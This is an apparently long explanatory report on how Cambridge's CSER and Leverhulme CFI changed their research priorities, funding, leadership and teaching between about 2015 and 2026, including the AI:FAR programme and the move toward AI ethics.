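By 2022 some of CSER's best-known work was not about AI. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) credits CSER with 24 publications that year and singles out two. *Climate Endgame* (2022), whose lead author was CSER's Luke Kemp, argued that scientists had neglected the possibility of warming severe enough to make societies collapse, and proposed a research programme on it. The other urged governments to prepare for huge volcanic eruptions. CSER's researchers also advised governments on pandemics, AI and the nuclear risks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

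### The argument over methods

Some of CSER's researchers were also unhappy with how their field reached its conclusions. One paper in the 2020 report reviewed the methods people had used to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe. It found that no method was best for every purpose, and criticised the field for often repeating figures based on poor versions of these methods when better versions existed.

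Kemp went much further in *Democratising Risk* (2021), which he wrote with Carla Cremer, the former FHI scholar who has criticised Bostrom's leadership. They argued that a small, unrepresentative group had built the study of existential risk on contested moral ideas, including longtermism and the hope that technology will transform humanity. The usual definition of existential risk includes the loss of humanity's potential, so somebody has to decide what that potential is. Someone who hopes that people will settle other galaxies might see a peaceful world that never did so as a catastrophe, while most people would not. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to separate the study of extinction from these ideals, bring in a wider range of people and methods, and give the public more say.

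A defender of the older approach can reply that people don't have to be longtermists to fear extinction, and that a broader group of researchers won't necessarily make better estimates. Cremer and Kemp have a stronger case about definitions than about priorities. They are right that the definition contains a moral choice, but someone could accept this and still think that AI is far more dangerous than climate change.

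Researchers also disagree about how catastrophes happen. *Climate Endgame* examined how warming could lead to famine, conflict and disease, which could then make each other worse. Researchers who think this way have less reason to rank the threats separately and concentrate on the largest. Some of CSER's staff took a similar view in a public statement on the field's goals and values, which CSER (2024) announced that March. The signatories pointed out that COVID-19 had made societies less able to deal with other problems, such as inequality and political polarisation.

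The dates don't support the idea that this critique drove AI work out of CSER. The environment was already one of CSER's main subjects in 2018, three years before *Democratising Risk*. Both critics had also worked on AI. In 2020 Kemp co-wrote two papers on the international governance of AI, including one on whether a single body should be in charge of it. The same year, Cremer and CSER's Jess Whittlestone proposed a way to identify early warning signs of major progress in AI. The critique seems to have reflected a variety that already existed at CSER.

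### What was AI:FAR?

AI:FAR describes itself as a collaboration between CSER and CFI that aims to make the long-term effects of AI safe and beneficial. Ó hÉigeartaigh directs it. Its researchers mostly study how governments and companies should manage AI, and how to tell what an AI system can do.

AI:FAR's list of publications, *Academic papers*, begins in 2018. One of the first entries is a report on the malicious use of AI, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and three CSER colleagues wrote with people from FHI, OpenAI and several other organisations. The following year Haydn Belfield presented a proposal for the international governance of AI at a UN meeting. It was one of six chosen from 108 submissions. Shahar Avin developed role-playing exercises in which participants act out possible futures for AI. Burden worked with the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo on measuring the abilities and side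 effects of AI systems.

In its early years AI:FAR also studied AI in particular settings, such as farming and the response to COVID-19. AI:FAR's *Research themes* describes the programme's work as "now heavily focused" on powerful general-purpose AI and the companies and other organisations developing it. In 2023 the programme's researchers helped write papers on regulating the most advanced AI models and on testing models for extreme risks. In 2024 Belfield and Avin contributed to a long report on whether governments could control the development of AI through the computing power it needs. Ó hÉigeartaigh also works with researchers in China on AI governance.

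AI:FAR moved closer to the concerns of FHI and GovAI, while much of CSER moved away from them. Several AI:FAR papers had co-authors from GovAI, and one was published as a GovAI report.

The programme's leaders also moved from CSER to CFI. In May 2023, when CSER announced that Matthew Connelly would be its next director, *New CSER Director* said that Ó hÉigeartaigh was staying at CSER and would concentrate more on AI governance and safety. By January 2025, CSER listed him and Burden as alumni, while Belfield was still on its staff. By September, CFI's page about the programme, *AI*, listed Ó hÉigeartaigh as director, Burden as a co-director and Belfield as a research fellow.

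Neither centre has publicly explained these moves. CFI was an obvious place for the programme because the centre focused entirely on AI and Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped to create the centre. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Burden moved while Connelly was director, so his priorities may have played a part, but there is no direct evidence of this. Ó hÉigeartaigh had already been developing a programme at CFI for years, so the move may have changed his formal affiliation more than his work.

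### How much of CSER's work was about AI?

No source gives CSER's output by subject for every year, so the table combines four measures. A publication counts as AI work if its title or description is about AI. A researcher counts as working on AI if AI:FAR lists an AI paper of theirs from 2023 or 2024.

| Date | What the count covers | About AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 – May 2018 | Subjects of CSER's landmark publications | 1 | 3 |
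| Late 2019 – early 2020 | Papers and policy reports | 2 or 3 | 12 |
| 2022 | Publications | Up to 10 | 24 |
| January 2025 | Research staff, excluding the director and deputy | 3 | 11 |

The range in the second row depends on whether a report about privacy and personalised targeting counts as AI work. The 2022 figure is a rough upper limit because some of the ten AI papers AI:FAR listed that year may have belonged to CFI rather than CSER. The rows measure different things, so they can't show a precise rise or fall, but AI was a minority subject in all of them.

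Without duplicates and papers on other subjects, AI:FAR's list of papers contains 14 on AI from 2021, ten from 2022, 14 from 2023 and ten from 2024. Some have dozens of authors, only one or two of them at Cambridge, so the totals exaggerate how much the programme did by itself. Still, there is no sign in them that the programme's AI research was dying out.

Avin, Belfield and the mathematician Maurice Chiodo were the only people still working on AI at CSER in January 2025. If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Burden had stayed, five out of 13 staff would have worked on AI, a large share for a centre with so many subjects. AI researchers had been a minority for years, but CSER itself had so few left because of the departures.

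The position in 2026 is less clear. In August, the Centre for Science and Policy, a Cambridge organisation, still named Burden and Belfield as members of CSER in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*. But that list is out of date, since CSER had moved Burden to its alumni at least 19 months earlier. AI:FAR's list of papers stops in 2024, so it is also hard to tell how active the programme has been since.

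### Who paid for it?

CSER has usually relied on a few grants at a time, several of them for research on a particular subject. Its closest equivalent to core funding was a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, a charity that supports research at Cambridge. Philanthropists and foundations matched the grant, and CSER expected the money to sustain its research from 2019 to 2024.

| Funder | Period | Amount | Purpose |
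|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | 2015–2018 | Not given | Extreme technological risk |
| Isaac Newton Trust | 2019–2024 | Not given | CSER's research in general |
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | From about 2020 | Not given | Science, policy and communication of global risk |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2019 and 2021 | $235,000 | General support for CSER |
| Future of Life Institute | 2023 | $1 million | A new director, among other things |
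| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2024 | $280,000 | AI:FAR |
| UK Research and Innovation | Until at least July 2029 | Not given | Links between researchers and government |

Tallinn, one of CSER's founders, came to support AI work at Cambridge through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from him and a few other donors. In the first half of 2021, the fund recommended $145,000 of Tallinn's money for CSER. In the same round, it recommended $1 million for the research group of David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge who was not on CSER's staff, though he became an affiliate. In 2024, it recommended $280,000 for AI:FAR and nothing for CSER as a whole.

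These are the fund's recommendations, not a complete record of what Tallinn gave. He and the fund's advisers may have thought that CSER had enough money from elsewhere. But a donor who cared mainly about AI didn't have to pay for research on volcanoes. *A primer and some reflections on recent CSER work (EAB talk)* describes it as common for donors to support some of CSER's subjects and not others. This made it easier for the AI programme to raise its own money, but it meant CSER couldn't rely on donors' interest in AI to pay for its other work.

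AI:FAR's independence also had risks. The fund's lists for 2025 and 2026 include many other AI groups but no grant to the programme or CSER. The lists don't show who applied, so we can't tell from them whether the fund turned either down. AI:FAR may also have other donors.

### Why did Connelly leave?

Matthew Connelly was a historian at Columbia University who had studied official secrecy and run a research programme on the history and future of threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Rees hoped that Connelly would be a major stimulus to the centre's "wide-ranging work", according to CSER's announcement (2023). He was a sensible choice for a centre with so many subjects, but he was not an AI specialist.

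The Future of Life Institute recommended the $1 million grant in 2023. It said that its support had allowed CSER to fund a director for five years, and that CSER could not otherwise have recruited someone of Connelly's calibre. Connelly started in July 2023. In March 2024, CSER announced that the historian Yuval Noah Harari was joining as a research fellow (CSER, *Matt Connelly on Something you should know podcast*, 2024).

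Connelly left in January 2025, about three and a half years before his post was due to end. CSER's *Matthew Connelly* gives the dates but no reason, and neither he nor Cambridge appears to have given one elsewhere. He is now Columbia's vice dean for AI initiatives. That job could have drawn him back, but it isn't clear when Columbia offered it. He still had a research project there in 2024, History Lab, for which the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $27,000 that year.

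CSER's finances are another possible reason. The Isaac Newton Trust's grant covered the years to 2024, and the grant that funded CSER's 2020 recruitment ran out in August 2024. A director who had hoped to work on history and policy may have had to spend much of his time raising money. This is speculation, but CSER's advertisement for his successor gives it some support.

CSER wanted a new director who could raise funds and "secure longevity for the Centre within the University". Applications closed on 25 November 2024, and the post was for one year "in the first instance" from 13 January 2025. Candidates could take it part-time or on secondment from another employer.

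The one-year term is surprising because, if the Future of Life Institute's money was for the post and not for Connelly personally, there should have been enough left for more than three years. Perhaps the funder had to approve a new director before CSER could use the rest. The university may also have wanted a temporary director while it decided what to do with the centre, which by then was part of the new Institute for Technology and Humanity. Neither CSER nor the Future of Life Institute has said what happened to the remaining money.

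It is odd to hire someone to secure a centre's future on a one-year contract, because raising a large grant can easily take a year and a donor would want to know who would be in charge afterwards. But Cambridge did look for a replacement, unlike Oxford with FHI.

### CSER under Amadae

S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki, became director in March 2025. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*, she studies nuclear war, climate change and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. She already knew some of CSER's AI work, having published a chapter with Avin in 2019 on machine learning in nuclear weapons systems.

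She has been director for longer than the one year advertised. The institute still listed her in the role in June 2026, so Cambridge must have either extended the post or appointed her on better terms than it first offered. The university has not published her contract.

Fundraising was an early part of Amadae's job. The philanthropist Carl Feinberg, who supports CSER, held a reception for her at his home in Manhattan. Cambridge in America's *New CESR Director Welcomed at New York City Reception* reports that she told the guests it was time for CSER "to have global reach". Deborah Prentice, Cambridge's vice-chancellor, also came, and called the centre "a brilliant jewel". Her presence was useful to CSER, even though a vice-chancellor can be expected to say kind things in front of a donor. By contrast, when FHI's funder spoke to Oxford's vice-chancellor, it was to complain about how the university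 was treating the institute.

CSER has also found public money. In April 2026 it advertised for a researcher to work on the Evidence Exchange, a programme that will help civil servants and the public find research and training at British universities. UK Research and Innovation, the government's main research funding agency, is paying for the programme. The post is funded until 31 July 2029, according to the University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026). That is a long contract by CSER's standards, but the work is about how governments use research in general, and the advertisement doesn't mention AI or extinction.

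Amadae's most prominent project in 2026 has been on nuclear weapons. In May the university announced that it was helping to launch an open course on them, and she warned that a new arms race might be under way. She is also finishing a book on what she calls "computational tyranny", the way digital media increasingly surround people's communication and life together. The book is partly about AI, but its main subject is political freedom, whereas the AI researchers who left for CFI mostly study how to test and regulate the most powerful models.

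## How did CFI move toward AI ethics and the humanities?

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) moved toward AI ethics, the study of the fairness, meaning and social effects of AI, mainly by adding new subjects to its research. Some of its first projects were already in the humanities, and it still has programmes on long-term safety and on measuring intelligence. But its value alignment project ended, it no longer lists Oxford as a partner, and most of its newer projects concern AI that people already use.

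Most of the evidence comes from CFI, Cambridge and the centre's funders. They have described the projects in much more detail than their reasons for choosing them.

### What the Leverhulme Trust paid for

CFI was one of four new centres that the Leverhulme Trust chose in a competitive call, according to Trinity College Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures*. The trust had asked for "bold, disruptive thinking", a criterion that many kinds of research could meet.

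The Leverhulme Trust's terms for later rounds are more specific. *Restricted Call*, a notice from Cambridge's centre for data-driven research, C2D3, gives a limit of £1 million a year for five to ten years, so CFI's £10 million over ten years would have been the maximum. Applicants can choose any topic outside medicine, but the trust expects them to integrate the social sciences and humanities, and it doesn't want to fund a centre that duplicates an existing one of similar size. Bournemouth University's *Leverhulme research centres internal expressions of interest* (2020) also told researchers that the trust hoped bids would bring in these subjects "authentically".

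A purely technical AI-safety centre would have struggled under these terms. If the 2015 call had similar terms, CFI also needed to be clearly different from CSER, where Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had developed the proposal. Consistent with this, he wrote in his announcement that CFI would put the long-term safety of AI "at its core", but would also cover subjects beyond the AI catastrophes and superintelligence that CSER studied.

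The trust also expects the host university to contribute a good deal. The University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Research Centres Briefing* (2026) warned staff considering an application that these centres can cost their departments money. Under the previous rules, the trust paid for replacement teaching for up to a third of a leader's time over three years, while a director needed extra time for all ten years. Cambridge probably contributed a fair amount of its professors' time as well as hosting CFI.

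The grant was to support about ten postdocs at Cambridge and its three partner groups, or "spokes": Nick Bostrom's at Oxford, Stuart Russell's at Berkeley and one at Imperial College London under Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics. Ó hÉigeartaigh particularly valued the grant's length. He hoped it would let talented people expect lasting careers in the field, and he planned to raise further, longer-term funding.

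### What came after the grant?

CFI opened in October 2016, so its ten years would end in October 2026. The end could come some months later, because Ó hÉigeartaigh expected most of the research jobs to start only in April 2017. Neither the trust nor Cambridge appears to have published the exact date.

Nobody has announced a single grant to replace it. The Leverhulme Trust's *Trustees’ Annual Report and Financial Statements 2024* (2024) records that the trust chose another AI centre in March 2025, to study interactions between human life and AI. This is a new centre, not an extension of CFI. Glasgow's briefing was preparation for a further round. CFI could perhaps apply, but under the rule against duplication it would presumably have to show how it differed from the newer AI centre.

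CFI has been seeking money from several sources. It has project grants from foundations and public agencies, and it teaches degrees. In *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, the University of Cambridge invites companies and philanthropists to support the centre, and refers anyone who wants to discuss a large gift to its head of fundraising for the arts and humanities.

The centre's leadership was also temporary in 2026. Its academic director, Stephen Cave, had become co-director of the institute that contains CFI, so the centre advertised for an executive director as cover for one year from 1 January 2026. C2D3's *Research Professor and Executive Director* describes a three-day-a-week post that was open only to people already at Cambridge and included fundraising. Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, and was already a research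 associate of CFI, took the job. Her year was due to finish within months of the end of the Leverhulme grant.

### The partner groups

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) still named Oxford as a partner when it advertised a teaching job in early 2023. The notice for the 2026 directorship mentioned only the leaders at Imperial and Berkeley. FHI's closure in between is the obvious explanation, though CFI hasn't given one. The Oxford Martin School had also been part of the original collaboration, but there is no sign that Cambridge kept a partner there. Oxford's share of the work may already have been declining before FHI closed. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who had worked at FHI, finished his role at CFI in 2019.

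The Imperial group remains, co-led by Shanahan, who has also worked as a scientist at DeepMind. Its early work was mostly on how to compare the abilities of machines and animals, but it has also worked on the ethics of conversational software. For that project, the researchers set out to survey several systems being developed at Imperial and work out how designers could deal with ethical problems during development.

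It is harder to tell what the Berkeley group still does for CFI. CFI listed Russell as the group's leader, but on a page of finished projects. Those projects include value alignment, the subject he founded CHAI to study. His share of the Leverhulme grant was roughly a tenth of the total.

### How the projects changed

Early research at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence covered a mix of topics. The centre's *Completed Projects* lists projects on value alignment and autonomous weapons, and one on "horizon-scanning" that mapped possible breakthroughs and their consequences to give people some warning.

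Alongside these, researchers asked what kind of politics could control AI, and how scientists' values affect how they study intelligence. One project compared AI systems with non-human agents people already know how to deal with, such as companies and nations. Price, who directed the centre in its first years, described its projects on democracy and on stories about AI as mainly social science and humanities. So CFI took up these subjects early on, not after its technical work had failed.

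Within a few years of opening, CFI was also trying to influence present-day policy. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight* credits CFI's research with getting AI governance into the remit of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government advisory body, and says CFI members led one of four tracks at a UN summit on AI. These are the university's claims about its own influence.

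Many of CFI's first projects seem to have ended around 2020. Three project leaders, David Runciman, Anna Alexandrova and Stephen John, finished in March 2020. Runciman is a political theorist and the other two are philosophers of science, so some of CFI's original humanities work ended too.

By September 2025 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had organised its research into five programmes. Two were Kinds of Intelligence and AI:FAR, the long-term safety programme it shared with CSER. The other three studied stories about AI and the questions of justice it raises, AI's effects on trust and democracy, and how people design AI.

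In the AI Narratives project, a collaboration with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence study how stories and non-fiction about intelligent machines affect the way scientists develop AI and governments regulate it. People imagined such machines long before they could build any. In Greek myth the god Hephaestus had golden servants, and the Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot". The researchers started with English-speaking countries in the West. A second project, funded by DeepMind and the Templeton World Charity Foundation, compared stories from these countries with those from other parts of the world.

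This has some bearing on AI risk, because people whose idea of a dangerous AI comes from films about robot uprisings may dismiss less dramatic dangers or misunderstand what safety researchers are worried about. Tomasz Hollanek, another CFI researcher, leads a project that pursues the same aim in a practical way. According to *Rethinking Desirable AI*, it gives journalists and public relations specialists resources for writing about the risks and benefits of AI without repeating misleading stories.

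CFI's projects on gender, race and global inequality use feminist theory and research on race and colonialism to study who benefits from AI and whom it harms. One of their examples is a Google tool that labelled photographs of some Black people as gorillas. Google responded by removing the label "gorilla". CFI's researchers call this a "solution", in quotation marks, presumably because it stops one offensive mistake but doesn't teach the system to recognise people properly.

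The gender researchers also study more than the shortage of women in the AI industry, and another project examines how AI can worsen and repair racial injustice. Adams studies similar problems between countries, and her book *The New Empire of AI* (2024) is about the future of global inequality.

Researchers in design ethics try to turn principles into something developers can use. They point out that technology companies' "digital wellbeing" programmes mostly encourage users to change their habits, and they question why users should adjust when the companies could change the technology instead. According to CFI, its researchers are also building a tool to help developers of high-risk systems comply with the European Union's AI Act, which requires extensive documentation and a system for managing risk. The Mercator Foundation in Germany funds a larger project on just and sustainable uses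 of AI.

The compliance tool is easier to judge than the work on stories. Developers will either find the tool useful or not, but it would be very hard to show that a study of science fiction had changed how a government regulates AI.

### Kinds of Intelligence

The Kinds of Intelligence project was on CFI's first list in 2016 and never became a humanities programme, although philosophers have helped to lead it. According to CFI's *Kinds of intelligence*, the project's ultimate aim is to map the possible kinds of intelligence in animals, machines and combinations of the two. Researchers hoped that this would help them predict when AI might match human general intelligence, and judge the risks.

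CFI's funders and subjects have both been varied. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Creative Intelligence* records a grant of $214,733 for research in 2018 and 2019 on whether machines or animals can think creatively. From 2021 to 2023, DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for a project on measuring the abilities of AI systems.

One of the programme's tools is the Animal-AI Environment, a virtual world in which AI systems have to solve unfamiliar problems. It tests abilities rather than performance on a practised task. An animal that knows an object still exists when it is out of sight can use that knowledge in many situations, but an AI system may do well at a difficult game without it. In a 2022 paper listed in the PhilPeople database, researchers from Cambridge and Imperial compared people and AI systems directly in this environment.

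José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist from Valencia who worked with the programme from its early years, has extended this approach to language models. He and the psychologist Lucy Cheke now co-lead its laboratory for evaluating AI. Most AI tests produce a single score, such as the percentage of correct answers, that doesn't show which abilities the questions required. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which *Nature* published in 2026, he and his co-authors rated the questions as well as the systems.

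They used 18 scales for abilities and kinds of knowledge, including logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, understanding other minds, and natural science. *Scales++* (2025), which adapts the method to make testing cheaper, explains that the language model GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on each scale. Researchers can then build a profile of what a system can do and use it to predict how the system will perform on new questions.

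Suppose a system usually succeeds when a question needs level 2 quantitative reasoning but usually fails at level 4. It will probably fail a new physics question rated 4 on that scale, even if it knows all the physics. The ratings can also show that a test meant to measure reasoning mostly measures knowledge. One weakness is that a language model assigns the ratings, so its mistakes about what a question requires will affect the profiles.

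Cambridge Advance Online's page on Professor José Hernández-Orallo lists other recent work of his that would fit easily in a safety centre. In 2024 he co-wrote a paper in *Nature* reporting that language models had become less reliable as they became larger and better at following instructions. In 2026 *Science* published an article he co-wrote on keeping evaluations of AI risk proportionate.

The credit is not CFI's alone, since Hernández-Orallo has also held a chair in Valencia, and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI's *Cognitive AI* presents the same laboratory as part of that centre's programme. The centre belongs to the same Cambridge institute as CFI.

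Another of the programme's leaders, the philosopher Henry Shevlin, took a job at Google DeepMind in May 2026. Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role* says he would work on machine consciousness, people's relationships with AI and preparation for artificial general intelligence, while continuing part-time at CFI. Cambridge was more flexible about this than Oxford had been with Allan Dafoe of GovAI, though Dafoe's conflict of interest was arguably worse.

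### Was it drift?

The best evidence that CFI drifted, in the usual sense of gradually abandoning its purpose without deciding to, is Ó hÉigeartaigh's promise to put long-term safety at the centre's core. The table compares CFI's early projects with the closest equivalents in its five later programmes. The matches are approximate because CFI hasn't said which projects it regards as successors.

| Subject in CFI's first years | Closest equivalent by September 2025 |
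|---|---|
| Value alignment | None by that name; AI:FAR covers safety more generally |
| Autonomous weapons | No separate project; some research on drones and on global politics |
| Horizon-scanning | "Futures and foresight" in AI:FAR |
| Policy and responsible innovation | AI:FAR and the design programme |
| Kinds of intelligence | A programme of its own |
| AI agents and persons | Research on consciousness in Kinds of Intelligence |
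| Politics and democracy | The programme on trust and society |
| Values in the science of intelligence | No clear equivalent |
| Stories about AI | A programme on narratives and justice |

CFI still works on some equivalent of nearly every subject in its original programme. The main thing it has lost is technical research on value alignment. Its work on autonomous weapons has also changed. One of the newer projects treats drones partly as a cultural subject and studies how people imagine a society that uses them.

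The narratives project grew into a programme, and research on gender, race and design became a much larger part of CFI's work than it had been in 2016. Recent appointments reflect the same shift. The Institute for Technology and Humanity announced two new assistant professors at CFI, Dorian Peters in ethical design and Lucius Caviola in the social science of AI. Neither post was in technical AI safety, though Caviola's research on AI's effects on society could include long-term effects.

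The centre's leaders now describe its purpose differently too. Price called the creation of machine intelligence "a once-in-a-planet's-lifetime event", which could have come from FHI. When Adams joined, she praised CFI's research on the "societal impacts and implications of AI" and said she wanted AI to serve the public interest, according to *Dr Rachel Adams*, published by the Institute for Technology and Humanity. Almost any AI ethics institute could have made her statement. However, both statements are short and promotional, and Cambridge still quotes Stephen Hawking's warning at CFI's launch that AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity.

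CFI kept its long-term work but added a lot of work on AI ethics and the humanities, which changed the centre's balance considerably.

### Why did the balance change?

The Leverhulme Trust's interest in the humanities helps explain why CFI was broad from the start. It doesn't easily explain why the balance changed later, since the centre had the same grant throughout. But the grant was long enough to leave CFI free to change, because the centre didn't have to ask a safety-minded donor for more money every two or three years.

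The structure of the collaboration probably mattered more. Bostrom and Russell, the two partners most closely associated with the long-term dangers of AI, worked elsewhere and had their own institutes. Russell already had CHAI, so he had no need to build a second alignment group through CFI. When FHI closed and the alignment project ended, CFI was left with the people at Cambridge, many of whom were philosophers or scholars of culture and design.

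Its leaders' disciplines had a similar effect. Price is a philosopher, although his deputy worked on machine learning. Adams has degrees in English literature, human rights law and philosophy, according to the World Economic Forum's *Rachel Adams*. But she became executive director in 2026, when the change was already well under way, so her appointment can't have caused it and is better understood as a result.

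Grants strengthened particular subjects at CFI. Mercator funded design ethics, and DeepMind and Templeton funded the comparison of stories from around the world. But CHAI, GovAI and AI:FAR all received money for long-term safety in these years, so CFI's humanities researchers did not choose their subjects simply because no other funding was available.

Teaching gave the centre another reason to hire ethicists. In early 2023 CFI advertised for someone to direct its "expanding" degree programmes, with substantial experience of developing postgraduate courses on the ethics and impact of AI. Someone with that background will probably do research on ethics too. But the narratives project began before this expansion, so students' interest may have reinforced the change but could not have started it.

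CFI's researchers also argue that AI systems have already repeated racial and sexual prejudice, and that the stories people tell about AI influence what engineers build and what governments regulate. On this view, research on present harms is part of making the future of AI go well. A centre that ignored these harms until machines became far more powerful would have learned little about how to make companies correct their mistakes.

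Someone who thinks AI could cause human extinction might object that many university departments can study bias and design, while few people work on keeping very capable systems under control. Ten years of flexible funding was rare, and on this view CFI should have spent more of it on the neglected problem. The objection is reasonable, but it is weaker because Cambridge had other long-term AI research. It also assumes that CFI could have recruited a strong technical group, when the natural candidates already had positions at CHAI and in companies.

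There is little evidence that CFI as a whole ever decided that present harms mattered more. If it had, it probably would not have become the main home of AI:FAR by 2025. AI:FAR's leaders now work in the same centre as the researchers on gender and global inequality. The two groups have a joint project on how AI affects international politics, chaired by Haydn Belfield of AI:FAR and Kerry McInerney, who also belongs to the narratives programme.

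## Has Cambridge made its two centres permanent?

Cambridge has given CSER and CFI a fairly secure home in the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH). CFI now has permanent academic posts, partly because students want to take its degrees. CSER is trying to create permanent posts in the same way, but its new academics have funding for only three or four years, and the first two will keep their jobs only if a new master's course succeeds. None of the permanent posts Cambridge has advertised is specifically for research on AI risk.

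Most of the evidence comes from job advertisements. They state contract terms more clearly than the university's announcements do, but they show only what Cambridge offered, not what the successful candidates signed.

### One institute, three centres

The university launched ITH on 21 November 2023, with the philosopher Stephen Cave as director. According to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, it brought "three established Cambridge research centres under one banner". The third, alongside CSER and CFI, was the Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA), which develops AI as well as studying it. One of its doctoral students was working on software that helps people with motor disabilities type with their eyes.

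CSER and CFI already had ties to the School of Arts and Humanities, one of the university's six schools, before they joined ITH. CSER's first host, CRASSH, belongs to the school, and a Global Humanities Initiative page, apparently from before ITH's launch, lists CFI directly under it. ITH is also part of the school, as a separate institution alongside the faculties, so the two centres don't have to work through a philosophy faculty, as FHI did at Oxford.

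The new institute doesn't seem to have come with an endowment. In *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023), CSER welcomed £10 million of government money for work on extreme risks, announced the day after the launch, but this was apparently national research funding and not a gift to ITH.

ITH has its own manager, who oversees its budget and recruitment and reports to the school's deputy secretary. The University of Cambridge's *Institute Manager* (2026) offers the job on a permanent contract and puts the institute's spending at about £6 million a year. The school's human resources team handles applications for academic posts, and CSER's job offers have also needed approval within the university. Public documents don't make clear who makes the final decision on whether a centre may create a post.

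The centres still have their own names, directors and research programmes, raise much of their own money, and have considerable influence over whom they hire. When CSER recruited two assistant professors in 2024, its director answered questions about the jobs, and the centre wanted candidates with complementary expertise. Shortlisted candidates met the head of ITH, but CSER told them the meeting was not part of the assessment.

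Cave now leads ITH with Anna Korhonen, who directs CHIA, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* page. He is also CFI's academic director. CSER's director does not co-direct ITH, so CSER probably has less say than the other two centres in how ITH spends its money.

### How can a degree make a centre permanent?

A degree can bring in fees every year, and the university needs academics to teach it. If enough students keep applying, the university has the income and a reason to create permanent posts, which continue when a research grant ends.

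CSER made this link explicit in 2024. The two assistant professors would lead its new one-year master's degree, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience. Their funding would initially last four years and depended on the course being "sustainable". After three years the university would review the posts "with a view to making the positions permanent".

A permanent director's post also depended on the MPhil. CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* sought a successor to Matthew Connelly after Columbia offered him a post as vice dean. It says the one-year appointment would allow time to make the case for a permanent one, and that this case was "conditional on the success" of the course.

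CSER hasn't said publicly how many students would make the course sustainable. Cambridge doesn't appear to have published how many are enrolled or how much of their fees reaches the centre, so the following example uses an invented figure for the fees.

Suppose CSER has to use MPhil fees to pay two assistant professors and a teaching associate. At the middle of the advertised pay scales, their salaries come to about £144,000 a year. Pension and national insurance contributions might bring the cost to £180,000. If the centre received £10,000 per student after the university's share, it would need 18 students. A third assistant professor would raise that to about 25, without counting administrators or rooms. In a year with too few applicants, someone would have to cover the shortfall.

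More students also mean more work for staff. Each student gets ten hours of individual supervision and writes three essays and a dissertation of up to 12,000 words, according to the University of Cambridge. With 25 students, staff would spend 250 hours on supervision and at least 48 on seminars, plus time on marking. CSER warned job applicants in 2024 that they would concentrate on designing the course at first, though there would be "opportunity for research". An academic whose job depends on teaching may be more secure than a grant-funded researcher but has less time for research.

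### The degrees so far

CFI started teaching several years before CSER. It runs its first degree, the part-time MSt in AI Ethics and Society, with the university's Institute of Continuing Education. By November 2023 the course was going into its fourth year. Its students included lawyers, artists and journalists, as well as people from technology companies, city councils and the National Health Service.

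| Degree | Centre | First students |
|---|---|---|
| MSt in AI Ethics and Society | CFI | About 2020 or 2021 |
| MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms | CFI | By November 2023 |
| MPhil and PhD in Human-Inspired AI | CHIA | October 2025, as planned in 2024 |
| MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience | CSER | October 2025, as planned in 2024 |
| PhD in Global Risk and Resilience | CSER | Not given; open for entry in October 2027 |

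The evidence of demand is encouraging but vague. In an undated notice for a teaching post on the MSt, the University of Cambridge mentioned "high student demand" and plans to increase enrolments. In early 2026, a few months after the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience was due to start, it called the MPhil "popular". But universities often describe their courses this way when recruiting staff, and without application figures outsiders can't tell whether the MPhil is meeting its target.

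The university expects to keep teaching the subject for a while. It is accepting MPhil applications until December 2026 for entry in October 2027. A full-time PhD usually takes at least three years, so doctoral students who start in October 2027 would finish in 2030 or later, after the initial funding for CSER's first two assistant professors has run out. Other departments could help supervise these students, but closing CSER while they were still there would be awkward.

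### Are the six new academics permanent?

The three centres of the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH) each gained two assistant professors for the academic year that began in 2025. ITH announced their names and subjects but not their contract terms, so the terms in this table come from job advertisements with matching titles or centres. The match is close for CFI and CSER but less certain for CHIA, whose advertisement didn't name the two specialisms.

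| Academic | Centre | Subject | Contract advertised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorian Peters | CFI | Ethical design | Permanent |
| Lucius Caviola | CFI | Social science of AI | Permanent |
| Charlotte Hammer | CSER | Global risk and resilience | Four years, with a review after three |
| Alexandru Marcoci | CSER | Global risk and resilience, with a focus on AI | Four years, with a review after three |
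| Ariel Goldstein | CHIA | Cognitive science and AI | Probably four years |
| Umang Bhatt | CHIA | Trustworthy AI | Probably four years |

Caviola's is the clearest example of a secure post. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Social Science of AI* offers employment until retirement age after a five-year probation, the normal terms for an established post. It also says the opening "reflects student demand for tuition and supervision" and CFI's plans to expand its courses. CFI has therefore already succeeded by the route CSER is attempting.

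Peters's post is also permanent, according to the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in AI and Ethical Design*. She was already an associate director of CFI in 2023, before the university gave her the permanent job. Both posts will outlast CFI's Leverhulme grant.

The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor (CHIA) x 2 (Fixed Term)* (2024) advertised four-year posts at CHIA, also for people who would lead new degrees. CHIA and CSER both started teaching later than CFI, which probably explains the difference. Cambridge seems to wait for several years of demand for a course before it creates permanent posts.

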